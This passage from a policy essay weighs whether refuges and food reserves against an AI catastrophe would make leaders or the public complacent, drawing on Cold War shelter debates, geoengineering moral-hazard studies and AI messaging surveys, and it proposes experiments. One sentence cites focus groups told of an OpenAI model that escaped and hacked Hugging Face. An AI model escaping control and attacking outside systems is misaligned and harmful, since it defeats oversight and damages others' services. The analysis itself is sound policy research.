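Americans argued about the same question during the Cold War. Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, defended shelters in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). The United States had promised to defend Western Europe, with nuclear weapons if necessary, and Kahn doubted that Soviet leaders would believe the promise if keeping it meant the death of nearly every American. He argued that shelters and evacuation plans would make it more believable by reducing the number of deaths. Kahn insisted that this number mattered, and guessed that the economy would recover in one year if 2 million Americans died, in 20 years if 40 million did, and in a century if 160 million did. Gruetzemacher's argument that food reserves would make leaders readier to order a shutdown has the same structure.

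Critics used much of Kahn's logic to reach the opposite conclusion. Leaders who thought their country could survive a nuclear war might take more risks in a crisis. And if Soviet leaders saw Americans moving into shelters, they might think an attack was coming and strike first.

Some evidence suggests that leaders take civil defence into account. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy asked whether people in cities within range of the missiles could leave before an American invasion. His civil defence chief, Steuart Pittman, told him that little could be done at such short notice. Nobody can say whether a better answer would have made an invasion more likely, but Kennedy's question suggests that both Kahn and his critics were right to think it might.

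Shelters also alarmed the other side. The clearest example is the Soviet civil defence programme, which some American analysts in the 1970s saw as a sign that Moscow thought it could fight and win a nuclear war. The CIA disagreed in a 1978 report, judging that the programme would not embolden Soviet leaders to run a higher risk of nuclear attack. A rival government might similarly misread refuges against AI. If one country moved its leaders and best engineers underground, another might conclude that the first was about to release something dangerous, and hurry its own AI projects.

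The public mostly did not relax. In 1961 Kennedy urged Americans to prepare for fallout, and magazines printed plans for home shelters. The historian Kenneth Rose finds in *One Nation Underground* (2001) that people argued intensely about shelters but few built one. Surveys regularly found majorities in favour of civil defence, but they mostly measured approval of the idea rather than its effect on people's views about arms control. Protests against New York's annual air-raid drill grew from about 30 people in 1955 to some 2,000 in 1961, after which the government stopped holding the drills.

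Something similar happened in Britain after the government published *Protect and Survive*, a booklet on how to live through a nuclear attack at home, in 1980. The historian E. P. Thompson responded with the pamphlet *Protest and Survive*, and membership of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament grew from about 4,000 in 1979 to about 100,000 in the mid-1980s. In 1982 the government cancelled a national civil defence exercise after around twenty councils refused to take part. This looks like risk salience, but NATO had also decided in 1979 to station new American missiles in Britain. The booklet was easy for protesters to attack, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the missiles.

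In 1983, the psychologists Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw compared survivalists with peace activists. The activists tended to believe that citizens could help prevent a nuclear war, while the survivalists tended to believe that they could live through one. People may have chosen their activities to suit beliefs they already held, so the study doesn't show that building a shelter makes anyone give up on prevention.

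### Who might relax about AI

Most of the experiments tested ordinary citizens, who have no say over when a company releases a model. Corry (2025) makes this objection to the geoengineering research in *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support*, a comment on a survey of about 2,500 Americans. The survey found that a balanced description of geoengineering made people slightly more worried about warming and left their support for emissions cuts unchanged. Corry calls it a "huge leap" to conclude that moral hazard is no reason to discourage research, because public opinion may not decide whether emissions fall. Gernot Wagner, who ran the Facebook experiments with Christine Merk, largely agrees. He told Anthropocene Magazine (*Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action?*, 2024) that public opinion "matters a lot less than what vested interests want".

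| Group | Access to a refuge | What they control | How they might react |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads of AI companies | Some can buy their own | How fast to build and release AI | Take more risk, if they trust the shelter |
| Senior officials | Government bunkers | Laws, budgets, emergency shutdowns | Delay regulation, or order a shutdown sooner |
| AI company staff | Few have any | Whether to report or refuse dangerous work | Probably little change |
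| The public | Almost none | Votes, protests, donations | Assume that the government has a plan, or become angry that it has no place for them |

Moral hazard is most plausible among people who have both a place in the shelter and influence over the risk. There are a few hundred or perhaps a few thousand such people, and a survey of the general public would not show how they behave. Private bunkers already give some of them an escape route. A public refuge adds to the problem only if it reserves places for them or gives them a new excuse for taking risks.

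The bigger danger may be that preparations give opponents of prevention an excuse. SRM360 reports that opponents of strict emissions cuts have promoted adaptation and removing carbon dioxide from the air as alternatives, though it is hard to tell whether this slowed the cuts. An AI company that opposed limits on its models could likewise point to a national refuge, even if its executives did not believe it would work.

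Officials can also overestimate how much preparation will weaken prevention. *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation* (2022) describes a game in which one player, the "policymaker", decided whether to use geoengineering, and the other players decided how much to contribute to preventing a climate disaster. The others kept contributing even when the policymaker used geoengineering. But policymakers expected them to contribute less and so did not use it, which left everyone worse off. A government might likewise refuse to store food for an AI emergency because it wrongly expected the public to become complacent.

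### What surveys about AI have measured

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how hearing about shelters changes people's views on preventing a loss of control, but several studies examine related questions.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about risks to jobs and children were the most effective at making people want to act, while messages about human extinction were the least effective in every demographic group. One explanation the paper offers is that people avoid thinking about death. A campaign for refuges would have the same problem.

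However, talking about extinction does not seem to distract people from AI's other dangers. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports this result from three experiments with 10,800 participants. This is modest evidence that people can worry about more than one thing at a time, though refuges compete with prevention more directly than AI's dangers compete with each other.

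The order in which people hear about AI's dangers may also matter. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious held focus groups with liberal and conservative Americans. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes an account of AI's dangers that built support for safety rules among both. The account began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to the OpenAI model that escaped and hacked Hugging Face, and ended with future catastrophes. An announcement about refuges would start with future catastrophes. But focus groups are small, and these did not discuss shelters.

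Direct evidence on fatalism is missing. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 49 per cent of 1,330 US citizens opposed new data centres in their area and 21 per cent supported them. Opponents presumably think they might stop a data centre, but many object to its electricity use rather than to AI. To measure fatalism, researchers would have to ask people whether anything they or their government does could prevent a loss of control.

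### How much complacency would cancel the benefit

The example refuge in the cost comparison raised the chance of recovery by only 0.0075 percentage points, against a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. That gain would disappear if building the refuge made people careless enough to raise the risk to 10.0075 per cent. It would also disappear if governments and donors responded to the refuge by cutting prevention spending by $22.5 million, which did as much good as the refuge in that comparison.

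No experiment so far could detect an effect that small, so the geoengineering results do little to reassure anyone proposing a refuge with a tiny expected benefit. They are more reassuring about preparations that would help many people. If food reserves and backup power raised the chance of recovery by one percentage point, complacency would have to increase the risk of catastrophe by a tenth, from 10 to 11 per cent, to cancel the gain.

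By the same arithmetic, if the refuge instead alarmed people enough to bring in an extra $22.5 million for prevention, that money would do as much good as the refuge itself.

### Presenting and paying for preparations

Governments could present refuges and reserves as protection against several disasters. This would be accurate, since pandemics accounted for most of the example refuge's value, and it would give people less reason to think that officials expected AI to escape. But hiding the AI purpose altogether would be wrong. Journalists would probably discover it, and while it stayed hidden, people would lack a warning that might lead them to demand prevention.

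Officials should also say how few people a refuge would hold and which disasters it probably would not survive. They should avoid language like the description of geoengineering as a "great solution", and the phrase "humanity's insurance policy" comes close to that.

Testing can correct exaggerated hopes. *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives the example of adding iron to the ocean so that plankton absorb more carbon dioxide. More than a dozen field experiments cast doubt on whether the method worked, although critics had feared that trials would make people complacent. If AI systems found most of the mock shelters in a trial search, publishing that overall result would make it much harder to cite refuges as a reason to relax.

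The most direct safeguard is a budget rule. A legislature could forbid funding refuges from the AI safety budget and require a dollar of new prevention spending for every dollar spent on refuges. The rule would be hard to enforce for long, because a government could count prevention spending it had already planned as new. Auditors would need to set a baseline for prevention spending before anyone proposed a refuge.

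### An experiment on refuges

Researchers could adapt Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo's method, hiding the purpose among other topics and letting people donate money they had earned. They would assign participants at random to read one of five articles:

- one on an unrelated subject;
- one on loss of control and ways to prevent it;
- the loss-of-control article, plus a paragraph on a public refuge against AI that admits its limits;
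- the same, but describing the refuge as protection against pandemics, nuclear war and AI;
- the same, but promising that the refuge would guarantee humanity's recovery.

Afterwards, participants could donate to an AI safety group and click on a petition for compulsory testing of AI models. They would also say how bad they think a loss of control would be, whether people can prevent one, and whether they expect a place in the refuge. The first two answers would distinguish between moral hazard, fatalism and risk salience. A second survey a month later would show whether any effect lasted.

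To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in donors from 15 to 14 per cent, each group would need about

16 × 0.145 × 0.855 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 20,000 people

Five groups would need 100,000 participants in total. Paying each of them £1.25, as Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo did, would cost £125,000 before other expenses, a small fraction of the price of a refuge.

This would still measure only the public. To study decision-makers, researchers could run a game with officials and AI company staff. One player, the developer, would earn more by moving faster, but doing so would also raise the chance that everyone lost their earnings. In some rounds a shelter would protect the developer's earnings, in others it would protect those of a few players chosen by lot, and in the rest there would be no shelter. If developers sped up only when the shelter was theirs, that would be a strong argument against reserving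 refuge places for AI developers. The stakes would be far smaller than in real life, so researchers should also follow any government that announces a refuge, comparing its prevention budget, AI laws and company lobbying with those of similar countries for several years before and after the announcement.
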